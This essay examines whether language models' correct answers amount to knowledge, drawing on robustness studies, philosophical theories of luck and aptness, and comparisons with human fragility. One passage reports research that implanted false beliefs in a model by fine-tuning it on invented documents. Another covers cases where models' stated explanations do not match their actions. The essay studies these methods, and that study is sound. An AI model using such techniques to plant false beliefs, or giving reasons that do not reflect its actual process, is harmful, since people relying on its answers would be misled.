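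The researchers tested whether memory explains the difference, since MNLI is old and widely available online. Models did no better on altered pairs whose first sentence appeared in a large body of published training data than on other pairs. The researchers also assembled 368 new pairs from recent Wikipedia text, using other language models to write most of the second sentences. Some pairs were in MNLI's style, and some avoided its most familiar clues, such as the word "not" in contradictions. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others, although they could not have seen any of the new pairs before. When the researchers instead removed the small grammatical words that carry such clues, the advantage reversed.

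High robustness can therefore be a bad sign. A model that answers correctly without the nouns is like the program that always prints 34, because it gives the same answer even when the words that justify it have been removed. The model may still rely on the nouns when the sentences are complete, but the experiment shows that it could have answered many of the questions correctly without them.

Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept about as much on ANLI as on MNLI (38 and 43). This could mean it relied less on MNLI's clues, but the researchers tested only 400 pairs from each set and warn against reading much into the result for one model.

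The researchers also found that some of the lost accuracy came from a model leaning towards one answer rather than from losing the ability to tell the cases apart. With nouns removed from the MNLI pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of them. It kept 22% of its advantage over guessing when judged by accuracy alone, but 49% after they corrected for its preference for that answer.

What a failure shows depends on what the edit did to the task:

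| What the edit does | Example | What failure suggests | What success suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a shortcut | Add the sesame clause | The model may use every number | It does not depend on that shortcut |
| Removes needed information | Delete the number of afternoon rolls | No fault, if the model objects | A number must come from memory or a guess |
| Makes the task harder | Change 36 rolls to 36,417 | A sound method may break down in long sums | The method has a wider range |
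| Makes the question ambiguous | "She packs some rolls into bags of six" | Nothing, as there is no single right answer | Nothing |

Of these edits, the sesame clause is the most relevant to understanding why the baker fills 14 bags. A single robustness score for all four would mix evidence about understanding with evidence about long sums and badly written questions.

### DECOY: confidence and irrelevant details

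An irrelevant detail can affect a model without changing its answer. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, looked for such effects with the DECOY benchmark, which contains 155 families of physics problems. The four prompts in a family differ in only one detail, and the correct answer is always the same. One family asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, which is 36 joules. Each prompt also gives the area of the laboratory floor, which is 10, 20, 40 or 80 m².

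In most families, a computer algebra program confirms that the detail is irrelevant by checking that its symbol is absent from the formula for the answer. The formula for kinetic energy, ½*mv*², for example, has no symbol for floor area. This avoids the problem of faulty paraphrases, because nobody has to judge whether two prompts have the same answer.

For each prompt *x*, the researchers calculated the probability *p*(*y* | *x*) that the model gives to the correct answer *y*. Their measure is the largest loss in the logarithm of this probability, compared with the family's first prompt, *x*₀:

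*S* = max over *j* of [log *p*(*y* | *x*₀) − log *p*(*y* | *x*ⱼ)]

A family counts as "sensitive" if *S* is at least 0.5, meaning the probability fell by a factor of at least 1.65. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered all four versions of the floor problem. But *S* was 1.03, so the model's probability for 36 joules was about 2.8 times lower with the largest floor area than with the smallest.

Sensitivity in this sense is a defect, because the model's confidence depends on something that makes no difference to the answer. Nozick's sensitivity instead requires a belief to depend on whether it is true. A model can have both kinds, for example if it correctly changes its answer when the mass changes but also loses confidence when the floor gets bigger.

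The researchers labelled 140 families for Qwen, with these results:

| Irrelevant detail | Families | Sensitive | Average *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated quantity, such as floor area | 35 | 34.3% | 0.52 |
| A quantity in the same units as the answer | 100 | 53.0% | 1.33 |
| The units used to state the same quantity | 5 | 100% | 9.02 |
| All | 140 | 50.0% | 1.40 |

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was sensitive on 22.9% of the same families and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek on 27.1%. Only 25 families were sensitive for both Qwen and Llama, so confusing questions do not fully explain the problem. These are open models from 2024 and early 2025, much smaller than the leading models of late 2026.

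Unlike the others, the last type of detail can change the work required. One family asks for a power in watts and states it as 200 W in one prompt and 0.2 kW in another. The second version requires a conversion, so the model may lose confidence because the task is slightly harder.

Among the other types, the largest effects came from distractors whose numbers equaled or nearly equaled the answer's. In one problem the correct torque, or turning force, is 6.928 N·m, and the prompt also mentions the torque of a separate machine. When that second torque was 6.9 N·m, *S* was 10.03. In another problem the answer was a force of 18 newtons, and mentioning a wall temperature of 18 °C produced an *S* of 2.30. The model seems to have reacted to the number itself, since a temperature is unlikely to be mistaken for a force.

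However, Qwen got the torque problem wrong in all four versions. It gave the certified answer a probability of about 10⁻²⁰ even before the drop, so the drop made no practical difference. A fall by a factor of 2.8 from 90%, by contrast, would leave the probability at 32%, and a randomly sampled answer would usually be wrong. We therefore can't learn much about safety from this measure unless we also know the starting probability. The count of sensitive families also includes families that the model always gets right and families that it always gets wrong, so it doesn't measure how many successes are brittle.

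### Predicting sensitivity from inside the model

Mishra and colleagues also tried to predict, before the model answered, which families would be sensitive. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. The researchers trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, on Qwen's hidden states. Given a randomly chosen pair of one sensitive and one stable family, the best probe scored the sensitive one higher 76.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

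A method that needs less computation, based on how uncertain the model was about its next token, reached 72.7%. With only 135 families in the comparison, this difference could easily be due to chance. A probe trained to predict whether the model would answer correctly reached 76.6%, which suggests that sensitive families are often simply hard ones. The researchers could not show that their probe works in areas of physics it was not trained on.

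Checking whether the model gave the same answer in repeated runs reached only 53.7%. This confirms that a model's stability on a fixed question is a poor guide to its stability when details change.

In 20 strongly sensitive families, the researchers then disabled four of Qwen's *attention heads*, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. On average this removed the loss of confidence, and nearly all of the effect came from a single head. Accuracy on 40 other families barely changed, from 70.0% to 71.3%. This suggests that the distractor interferes with the model's calculation at a specific place that isn't essential to how it solves physics problems. The same approach had no reliable effect in the other two models.

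### Stored and implanted beliefs

A model's answers might be brittle because it fails to use stable knowledge, or because the knowledge itself might be tied to particular wordings. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested the second possibility in ten open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones using the models' internal states. Then they added typing errors to the statements, rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated them, and trained new probes on the results.

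Probes on Llama 3.1 8B separated true from false almost perfectly on the original sentences from a simple set of facts. The separation got worse as the sentences became more unusual. It declined about as fast for questions the model had answered correctly as for the full set, so a correct answer was no sign that the underlying distinction was stable.

Negating the sentences, which reverses their truth values, did not harm one type of probe's ability to separate true statements from false ones. In this respect the model's internal state varied with the truth and not just the topic, which is closer to what Nozick wanted. The failures are harder to interpret, because heavy typing errors can make a sentence difficult for anyone to read, and a probe may fail only because the distinction has taken a form it cannot detect.

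Stability is not enough for knowledge, because a belief must also be true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave models false beliefs and tested how firmly the models held them. ("Belief" here means only that a model acts and answers as if something were true.) In their most successful method, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents written as if a false claim were true, such as that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F.

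The model then used 450°F when asked to write code for an oven, and reasoned from that figure when estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. It kept most of its false beliefs when the researchers told it that it had been trained on something false, and when another model argued against them for four turns. Stating a claim in the prompt instead produced a belief that the model often dropped when challenged. Editing particular parts of the network mostly failed to produce a consistent belief.

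Claims that contradict basic science were less stable. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text.

The cake belief passes many tests of robustness and is still false, so consistent answers across many altered questions do not guarantee truth, let alone knowledge. If the researchers could just as easily have chosen a false claim, even a true belief implanted the same way would fail globalised safety, because the method would have produced a false belief in a nearby case. This would be so even if the model's answers stayed the same however the questions were altered.

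### Who chooses the edits

In 2024 and 2025, researchers debated why models failed on altered school mathematics problems and on increasingly long versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Some took the failures to show a lack of reasoning, while others blamed faults in the tests. Similar doubts apply to any experiment of this kind, because the experimenter decides which altered questions to ask.

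An experimenter can search for edits that cause failure, as the model in *Hallucination-R1* does, or sample the edits that users are likely to make. A search suits Heller's standard and strong safety, because one nearby failure is enough to violate either. A search does not show how common failures are, so weak safety calls for a sample, which can estimate their frequency but can never show that there are none. If a model gets 60 randomly chosen rewordings right, we can reject a failure rate of 5% or more with about 95% confidence, because a model that failed that often would pass all 60 less than 5% of the time. This conclusion applies only to rewordings drawn in the same way, not to other kinds of edits.

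The mix of edits also affects the result. Suppose a model gets 98% of reformatted problems right and handles 70% of unanswerable ones correctly. It would score 84% on a test with equal numbers of each, and 95% on a test with nine reformatted problems for every unanswerable one. An experimenter can treat either score as the share of nearby possibilities in which the model succeeds only after showing that the mix matches how easily each case could have arisen.

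A well-controlled experiment can still establish what a correct answer depended on. Qu and Gomes's comparison of added text with and without numbers suggests that some of Llama-3.3-70B's correct answers depended on the absence of a stray number. Whether those answers were lucky also depends on how easily the question could have included such a number, and on whether the model would have used the same method if it had. Even a complete record of a model's answers to altered versions of the baker problem would not settle whether it reached 14 by good reasoning, since two different methods can succeed and fail on all the same edits.

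## Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Suppose a fault in the software that passes questions to a model adds ten to the first number in every problem and subtracts ten from the second. The baker's 36 and 48 rolls reach the model as 46 and 38. The model adds them, gets 84, divides by six and answers 14. It would also be right if someone reworded the problem, or if the baker made 42 rolls in the morning, because the two errors always cancel out in a sum. Asking how many more rolls she made in the afternoon would expose the fault, because the answer is 12 but the model would calculate 38 − 46.

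A model's answer can therefore remain stable under perturbation even when the model made a mistake in reaching it. This is a reason to judge a correct answer by the competence behind it.

### Accurate, adroit and apt

Ernest Sosa once defended safety as a condition on knowledge, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he later turned to conditions based on competence. His standard example is an archer, whose shot is *accurate* if it hits the target and *adroit* if it shows the archer's skill. In the 3:16 AM interview *the virtue epistemologist*, Sosa calls an attempt *apt* if and only if its success manifests the relevant competence.

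A shot can be accurate and adroit without being apt, meaning accurate because of the archer's skill. *Epistemic Explanations*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, retells Sosa's case of a skilful shot that one gust of wind blows off course and another blows back. The arrow hits the target because of the second gust. The copying errors in the baker problem are equivalent to these gusts if the software makes them only once, by chance.

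| Shot | Answer to the baker problem | Accurate | Adroit | Apt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilful, and hits | Adds 36 and 48, divides by six, answers 14 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skilful, but a gust carries it away | Receives 42 instead of 36, answers 15 | No | Yes | No |
| A beginner's fluke | Adds 36 and 48 to get 90, divides by six to get 14 | Yes | No | No |
| Skilful, and two gusts cancel out | Receives 46 and 38, answers 14 | Yes | Yes | No |

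Both lucky successes in the table involve intervening luck, but only the beginner's fluke involves bad arithmetic. Someone who checked the model's calculations without comparing its numbers with the question would miss the other.

### Safe but not competent

Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, argues that aptness and safety are separate demands, even though skill normally protects people from error. On his view, people want knowledge both to be free of luck and to come from the knower's ability, and neither guarantees the other. This was a change from his 2005 theory, which relied on safety alone, as Carter recounts in *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*.

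Pritchard's example of safety without ability is a man called Temp, who judges the temperature of a room by a broken thermometer whose reading fluctuates at random. Whenever Temp looks at it, a hidden helper adjusts the heating until the room matches the reading. Temp's beliefs are always true and, as long as the helper stays at his post, could not easily have been false. Pritchard denies that they are knowledge, because their truth has nothing to do with Temp's ability. They are true because the helper changes the room's temperature to fit the reading, whereas a thermometer's reading should depend on the temperature.

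A program that prints random numbers would be in Temp's position if an examiner rewrote each question to fit the number printed. It would pass any test that the examiner supervised. A model that sends its sums to a calculator also relies on help, but its answer depends on the question, and we can credit the success to the model and calculator together.

The permanent copying fault is harder to classify. The fault leaves the total of 84 unchanged, so the answer still depends on how many rolls the baker made, and the model does not get such sums right by accident. Perhaps the success is apt if we credit it to the whole system. But a model that has the baker making 46 rolls in the morning does not fully understand why she needs 14 bags, even if its answer is not lucky.

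A belief can also be safe without being knowledge when there is no hidden helper. Wolfgang Schwarz discusses someone who uses Newton's laws to predict that asteroids will not collide, in a case where those laws only happen to give the right answer. The prediction is arguably true in every nearby possibility, but Schwarz denies that it is knowledge. He concludes that the kind of luck that rules out knowledge does not depend on how close the possibilities of error are.

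### Competent but not safe

It is easier to imagine the reverse, a success that comes from skill but could easily have been a failure. An archer shoots well in still air and hits the target a second before a gust that would have blown the arrow away. Many philosophers would say the same of Henry, who correctly identifies the one real barn among fakes. Some who define knowledge by ability alone reply that a belief formed through genuine ability is also safe, but *No Safe Haven for the Virtuous* objects that their arguments establish the wrong kind of safety.

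Guindon (2025) goes further in *Luck and normative achievements*, arguing that knowledge does not require safety. He suspects that defenders of the safety requirement argue in a circle, saying that Henry lacks knowledge because he could easily have been wrong, and then citing his lack of knowledge as evidence for the requirement. For independent evidence, Guindon looks at two other achievements that luck can spoil.

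A person can have good reasons for a belief without holding it for those reasons. Suppose two jurors know the same damning facts about a defendant, including that his fingerprints were on the murder weapon. Miss Proper infers from these facts that he is guilty. Miss Improper draws the same conclusion from them, but only because she reads in her tea leaves that the facts point to guilt. She could easily have read the opposite, so it is luck that she believes what her evidence supports, and her belief is not justified.

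Justification can survive another kind of luck, however. Fahim arrives at a gallery, sees that the walls look red and believes that they are. They are red, but his friend Efe had also installed red spotlights, which burned out minutes earlier. If the spotlights had been on, Fahim would have been in a position to know about them, and the look of the walls would not have been a good enough reason for his belief. Guindon thinks that the belief is plainly justified, even though it could easily have been unjustified.

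The other achievement is doing the right thing for the right reasons. In one example, Danny runs into a smoke-filled building to rescue her dog. Her elderly neighbours, who are usually home, are out. If they had been home, she would have saved the dog instead of them, which would have been wrong. Guindon holds that her actual rescue of the dog still deserves moral credit.

His argument runs as follows:

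1. Justified belief and morally creditable action are successes due to ability, and both exclude luck like Miss Improper's.
2. Both can still occur when they could easily have failed.
3. At least some knowledge is, or involves, an achievement of this kind.
4. So unless there is a principled reason to treat knowledge differently, we should expect it to be possible even when the person could easily have been wrong.

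The best reply is that there is such a reason. Justified beliefs, unlike knowledge, can be false, so it is unsurprising that justification offers little protection against nearby error. People also rely on those who have knowledge. *Achievements, Safety and Environmental Epistemic Luck* also resists the comparison, arguing that practical achievements differ from achievements in belief. It distinguishes two kinds of environmental luck, one more damaging to knowledge than the other, though it admits that the boundary is vague. A defender of safety can add that Fahim would have been using a worse method if he had ignored what he could learn about the spotlights, so that possibility should not count against his actual belief.

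Guindon's second gallery story avoids this last objection. Efe planned to paint the red walls white and light them red, but the shop sold her blue paint by mistake and she gave up. Fahim sees the red walls and seems to know that they are red, although he could easily have been looking at white walls under red light. This is a better counterexample to safety, but it depends on the intuition that Fahim knows, and Guindon himself says that intuitions should not settle the barn case.

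He also leaves open whether Fahim's luck is the same as Henry's. Henry is surrounded by actual façades, whereas the white walls exist only in a nearby possibility. A model that solves the plain baker problem where distracting clauses are common resembles Henry. It resembles Fahim if its worksheet has no such clauses but the teacher nearly chose one full of them. If Guindon is right, the model's success in this second case can be a genuine achievement, however brittle.

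### An irrelevant variable that does no harm

Aptness directs attention to how a system reached its answer, but a flaw in the method does not always make the success lucky. Vandenburgh gives a miniature example. A program has to report whether *x* is 0 or 1. It also receives *y*, which is 0 or 1 and has nothing to do with the question. The program calculates

*z* = *x* + 0.3*xy*

and outputs 1 if *z* is greater than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. There are only four possible inputs.

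| *x* | *y* | *z* | Output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 | Yes |

Writing the formula as *z* = *x*(1 + 0.3*y*) shows why it works. If *x* is 0, *z* is 0 whatever *y* is. If *x* is 1, *z* is at least 1, well above the threshold. The irrelevant variable *y* can change *z* but never the output, so every answer is safe.

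An analyst who examined how the program handled the last input would correctly report that it used *y*, and might conclude that it was right for the wrong reason. Vandenburgh therefore treats such findings as provisional evidence, which further facts can overturn. He recommends using them to design tests, as researchers did when they edited X-rays to see whether the Covid classifier's reliance on the background led to errors.

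The flaw is harmless only for certain coefficients and values of *y*. If the formula had −0.6 in place of 0.3, *z* would be 0.4 for the last input and the output would be wrong. The original formula would also fail if *y* could be −2, since 1 − 0.6 is 0.4. When we find an irrelevant factor in a model's reasoning, we should therefore ask in what circumstances, if any, it could change the answer.

### Good choices with bad explanations

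Chacón Sartori compared what a model chose to do with the reason it gave. In each round, the model received measurements of a computer system, wrote a hypothesis about what was limiting the system, chose a change and saw the result. He mainly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a check. He ran the experiments between December 2025 and January 2026, and both companies have since released stronger models.

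One task was to speed up ten small programs by changing how a compiler, which turns code into machine instructions, handled their loops. The model had only rough indicators of what the processor was doing, such as how often it failed to find data in its cache, or fast memory. The other task was to improve the training of a small image classifier, and there the model had direct access to the relevant errors and instabilities.

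An action succeeded if it improved the result. An explanation succeeded if the measurements changed as the model's hypothesis predicted. The last two rows of the table show the ranges that these percentages allow, assuming they cover the same rounds.

| | Speeding up programs | Training a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Possible changes | 12 | 24 |
| Action succeeded | 72% | 60% |
| Explanation succeeded | 41% | 90% |
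| Action succeeded, explanation failed | 31–59% | 0–10% |
| Action failed, explanation succeeded | 0–28% | 30–40% |

In the programming task, between 43% and 82% of the successful actions came with failed explanations. In training the classifier, the model more often gave a correct explanation but chose a bad action. In one round it correctly diagnosed that a change of training method had caused instability, but its fix left the error on new images 52% higher.

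Chacón Sartori acknowledges that a measurement can change for unrelated reasons, and that a correct explanation can fail the test if the indicators are too coarse to detect the effect. He puts the uncertainty in the explanation scores at 10 to 15 percentage points. The success rate for actions is also hard to interpret. In a supplementary test that varied how much of the earlier rounds the model could see, it averaged 33.3% with five rounds and 20.0% with ten, far below the headline 72%.

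### Were the good choices lucky?

Chacón Sartori, using Sosa's terms, calls such successes accurate but not apt. His main example is a program called jacobi-2d. The model recommended *vectorisation*, which makes the processor handle several numbers at once, and predicted fewer cache misses. The program ran up to 1.27% faster, but the miss rate stayed at about 22.2%. The speed-up must have come from something else, perhaps from the processor running more instructions in parallel.

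Yet his own account of why the choices worked counts against the view that they were lucky. He suggests that the model relied on patterns in its training data, which contain decades of advice on speeding up programs, and that these patterns "encode genuine heuristics". If so, the model recommended vectorisation for a simple loop because vectorisation usually helps simple loops, which looks like a limited competence.

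A farmer plants beans in a field every third year because he believes they let the soil rest. In fact, beans add nitrogen to the soil. His wheat does well the next year, and this is no accident, since farmers have passed the practice down for generations because it works. He is wrong about why the practice works, so he does not understand it.

The model similarly made two attempts, one to choose a change and one to explain it. Its failure to explain the change is good evidence that it did not understand why the program got faster. This conclusion needs no premise about luck, and the failed explanation does not make the successful choice lucky.

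A success rate of 72% does not by itself show that the model chose competently. If a change picked at random from the twelve would have helped in 70% of rounds, 72% would show almost no skill. The 1.27% speed-up is also so small that we would want to see it repeated before crediting the model with it. The evidence of competence would be much stronger if the model chose different changes for different programs and did clearly better than random choice.

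### Counting faulty solutions

Mathematics problems allow a more direct comparison because a grader can check each written step. A common measure, Pass@K, counts a problem as solved if at least one of *K* attempts has the right final answer. CoT-Pass@K also requires the same attempt to contain correct written reasoning, or *chain of thought*.

Suppose a model gets a problem right in 40% of its attempts, but only half of those have sound working. With four independent attempts,

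Pass@4 = 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87%

CoT-Pass@4 = 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%.

The gap depends on the number of attempts as well as on how often the working is faulty, so it is better to report the share of right answers with faulty working directly. In this invented case, that share is 50%.

The estimate also depends on the grader, which may itself be a language model. Suppose that 5 of 100 correct answers have faulty reasoning, and that the grader misjudges 10% of solutions of either kind. On average, it would flag 4.5 of the faulty solutions and 9.5 of the sound ones, for a total of 14%. That is nearly three times the true figure, and about two thirds of the flagged solutions would be sound. A grader should also distinguish a false step that the answer depends on from a slip that the model later corrects.

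### Is the written reasoning the real reasoning?

Even a perfect grader would judge only the working that the model wrote, which may differ from the process that produced the answer. A model might remember that the answer is 14 and write a textbook solution to go with it, so good working does not show that the answer was apt. It might also calculate correctly but describe the calculation badly, so an answer with bad working is not necessarily lucky.

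People also give plausible reasons for their choices that are not what influenced them, as Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found in a 1977 study that Chacón Sartori cites. He contrasts language models, which can always produce an explanation, with craftsmen who reliably know where to strike a chisel but cannot say how they know. But if being unable to explain a skill does not show that a craftsman lacks it, a bad explanation does not show that a model lacks it either.

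One of his own results supports the objection. When the models reasoned at greater length, the rate of mismatches between their actions and explanations fell from 50% to 20%, but the programs did not run faster. The standard version of the model had the most mismatches and the greatest speed-up. The quality of a model's explanations can therefore vary independently of the quality of its choices.

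Written reasoning can still influence an answer, but only if it comes before the answer, because a model builds on the text it has already written. In Chacón Sartori's experiments, the hypothesis came before the choice of action, so it could have affected the choice, but the order alone does not show that it did.

Chacón Sartori holds that understanding requires a good explanation and a good action that results from it. Philosophers call this connection *basing*. Miss Improper has the right evidence and reaches the right verdict, but she doesn't base the verdict on the evidence. Chacón Sartori infers from the mismatches that language models lack basing too. The mismatches don't establish this, because a model could base its choice on a false explanation, as the farmer does when he plants beans to rest the soil.

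### Evidence that would decide

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the written working by changing the working and letting the model continue. For example, if the model has written that the baker made 84 rolls, they can change this to 90. If the model now answers 15, it is using the written total. If it still answers 14, it may have had the answer before it wrote the working, or it may have detected the error and redone the sum. Asking for the answer with no working would help to separate these explanations, because a model that had memorised 14 should still be able to give it.

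Researchers can also change the model's internal state, as Mishra and colleagues did when they disabled a few of Qwen's attention heads. Finding the number 84 inside the model would show only that the total was available. If replacing 84 with 90 changed the answer to 15, this would be evidence that the model divides the total it has calculated, whatever reasoning it writes.

For the programming task, the most useful cases would be those where the stated reason and the suspected heuristic lead to different actions. Suppose vectorisation would speed up one loop without affecting cache misses, but would do nothing for a second loop, where a different change would reduce cache misses. A model that acts on its stated reason should choose differently for the two loops, while one that simply associates loops with vectorisation would recommend it for both.

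None of these tests alone would establish aptness. Changing the reading on Temp's thermometer would change what he believes, but the thermometer does not respond to the room's temperature. We also need to show that the process connects the answer to the facts of the problem in a way that generally leads to the truth. For the baker problem, this would mean finding that the model gets its total from the numbers in the question, that it gets its answer by dividing this total by the size of a bag, and that the same process gives the right answers when those numbers change. If so, the answer 14 would be apt even if the model explained it badly, and even if adding a clause about sesame seeds would have made the model answer incorrectly.

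## How fragile human understanding is

People also stop answering correctly when a question changes in ways that should not matter, yet we usually still say that they understand. If we hold models to a stricter standard, we need a reason. Experiments on people show how much their success varies, and understanding must be compatible with that much variation unless hardly anyone understands anything.

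### Arithmetic in the market and on paper

In 1985 Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann published a study of five children, aged 9 to 15, who worked as street vendors in Recife, Brazil. The researchers first acted as customers and asked 63 questions about prices and change. The children got 98% right. Later the researchers gave them a formal test based on the same sums. The children solved 74% of the word problems but only 37% of the bare sums.

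One 12-year-old sold coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each. Asked the price of four, he started from the price of three, which was 105, added 30 to get 135, and added 5 more to get 140. On paper, he multiplied 4 by 5 to get 20 and carried the 2. But he added the 2 to the 3 before multiplying by 4, instead of after, and wrote 200.

Five children are a small sample, but a much larger study found the same pattern. In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,436 children who work in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Nearly all the children handled complex sums at work, and they did well on hypothetical market problems too. *The Untapped Math Skills of Working Children in India* reports that many such children could price goods they did not sell, so they had not just memorised their own price lists. Yet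 the children struggled with the abstract sums that schools set.

Schoolchildren were more accurate than the working children on simple abstract problems, but only 1% could solve a market problem that more than a third of the working children solved. Esther Duflo, one of the researchers, told MIT News that schoolchildren do worse when a problem goes from abstract to concrete, and that for the working children "it's the opposite".

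The coconut seller understands why four coconuts cost 140, because he can build the total from parts and would do the same for five. His mistake on paper shows that he has not mastered the written procedure. It does not make his answer of 140 lucky, because he reached that answer by a different method.

Children can also have the habit that may explain the sesame mistake. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 young schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of them combined the numbers to get an age. They presumably knew that the animals had nothing to do with the captain's age, but they may have learned that a school problem always has an answer and that the answer uses the numbers given.

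### Solutions that people have but do not use

In the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays, if any ray strong enough to kill it would also kill the healthy tissue in its path. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only about 10% of students thought of this unaided. Others first read about a general who could not send his whole army down one mined road, and so captured a fortress by sending small groups down several. About 30% of them solved the tumour problem. When the researchers suggested using the story, about 75% solved it.

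If the groups were otherwise alike, about 45% of students could use the story but did not think to. The hint did not tell them how the fortress resembled the tumour, so students still had to make the main judgment themselves, as they would with a general instruction to check which facts matter. The remaining quarter failed even with the hint, so not thinking to use the story cannot fully explain their failure.

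People can also misidentify familiar things when they have very little time to look. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people photographs for about 60 to 70 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". They kept the exposure short to give the brain little chance to revise its first impression. They had altered some of the photographs by adding a pattern designed to fool a set of neural networks. People made more mistakes on these than on photographs with the same pattern added upside down, so poor image quality does not explain the effect. These mistakes do not show that the participants could not tell cats from dogs.

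### Altered analogies

These results show that people are fragile, but comparing their fragility with that of models requires testing both on the same edits. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave altered analogy problems to people recruited online and to OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

In one type of problem, the string "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet or replaced it with symbols, and printed the new order next to the problem. On the simplest problems, people did about as well as before, while the models did much worse. On the hardest ones, both did badly with every alphabet.

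Another type of problem was a three-by-three grid of digits with one cell blank. Moving the blank from its usual corner to a random cell cut GPT-4's accuracy from 81.0% to 47.7%. People scored 71.5% on the usual grids and 77.1% on the altered ones. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to GPT-4's accuracy or to people's.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) had already answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that shuffled alphabets require a solver to count positions, which language models do badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to find each letter's position without being told to, and did about as well as people.

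Lewis and Mitchell reply that the problems do not require counting. A solver only has to know which letter comes next, and GPT-4 named the next letter in the new alphabets without error. This weakens the excuse but does not remove it, because Gick and Holyoak's students also had the information they needed and failed to use it in a larger problem.

These results are now out of date for models. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, lost only 1.3 percentage points when names and numbers changed in school mathematics problems. Changes to familiar puzzles have continued to cause more errors. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found that the best of 11 models were nearly perfect on classic puzzles but did much worse on slightly changed versions.

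### Riddles without the trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, which is possible because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, so there could be four people.

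Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered each riddle and its altered version ten times. A hundred adults answered six questions each on paper, with no time limit. The models got 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones right, while people got 50.5% and 80.5%. About nine in ten of the models' errors on altered riddles came from treating the riddle as if it still contained a trick.

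Removing the trick changes the right answer, so a model that still brings in the grandfather is repeating an answer that no longer fits. Unlike the sesame mistake, this kind of error can count against sensitivity. Memorisation seems to be part of the cause. Given the first 40% of a riddle, models could complete up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. They did better on the riddles they had memorised but worse on altered versions of those riddles.

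But the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, so they compared models that had memorised many riddles with people who had not. People who know a riddle by heart might make the same mistake. Grzankowski and colleagues mention the Moses illusion, one of many familiar reasoning biases. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people answer "two", forgetting that it was Noah.

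Not all the models did badly, either. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 91% over both kinds of question. Even if it got every real riddle right, it must have got about 82% of the altered ones right, slightly more than people did. All nine models also ran without extended reasoning. With it, they might have noticed that the trick was gone.

### Coffee, stew and a stove

People and models made the same mistake in a study of everyday reasoning. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) asked 142 people and 46 models to choose the likelier of two ways to complete a short story. If soup is on the stove and Ali turns the stove on, the soup gets warmer, and both groups usually said so. If the soup is on the table when Ali turns the stove on, it should get colder, but both groups still tended to say that it gets warmer.

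Changing only the food made a surprising difference to people's answers. When coffee was on the table, 79% correctly said that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew. Some may have assumed that anyone who turns on a stove near a stew is about to heat it. That would be a sensible way to fill in a vague story, but it does not explain why people filled in the coffee story differently.

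People averaged 71% over all the questions, where guessing would give 50%. Two of the stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90% and 87%, but their errors were less like people's. The model whose errors were most like people's was Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model that scored 61%.

Inattention does not explain the human errors. The researchers gave questions to a second group and later repeated some of them. People who had answered a question wrong the first time were much more likely to get it wrong again. Some wrote justifications for their wrong answers.

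Studdiford and Lupyan also disabled some of Gemma's attention heads. Its answers became less like people's when they disabled heads that responded to particular objects, such as the painting or the mountain in a story. Disabling heads that responded to abstract relations, such as "north of", had much less effect. The researchers conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. They infer this about people from the similarity between human and model errors, because they disabled components only in the model.

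### Size, pattern and recovery

The table compares the studies that report accuracy for people and models before and after the same edit.

| Edit | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Blank moved in a digit grid | 71.5% to 77.1% | GPT-4: 81.0% to 47.7% |
| Digits replaced with symbols | 71.5% to 70.4% | GPT-4: 81.0% to 79.2% |
| Correct story listed second instead of first | 78% both times | GPT-4: 100% to 72% |
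| Correct story paraphrased | 78% to 70% | GPT-4: 86% to 72% |
| Trick removed from a riddle | 50.5% to 80.5% | Nine models: 84.9% to 50.7% |

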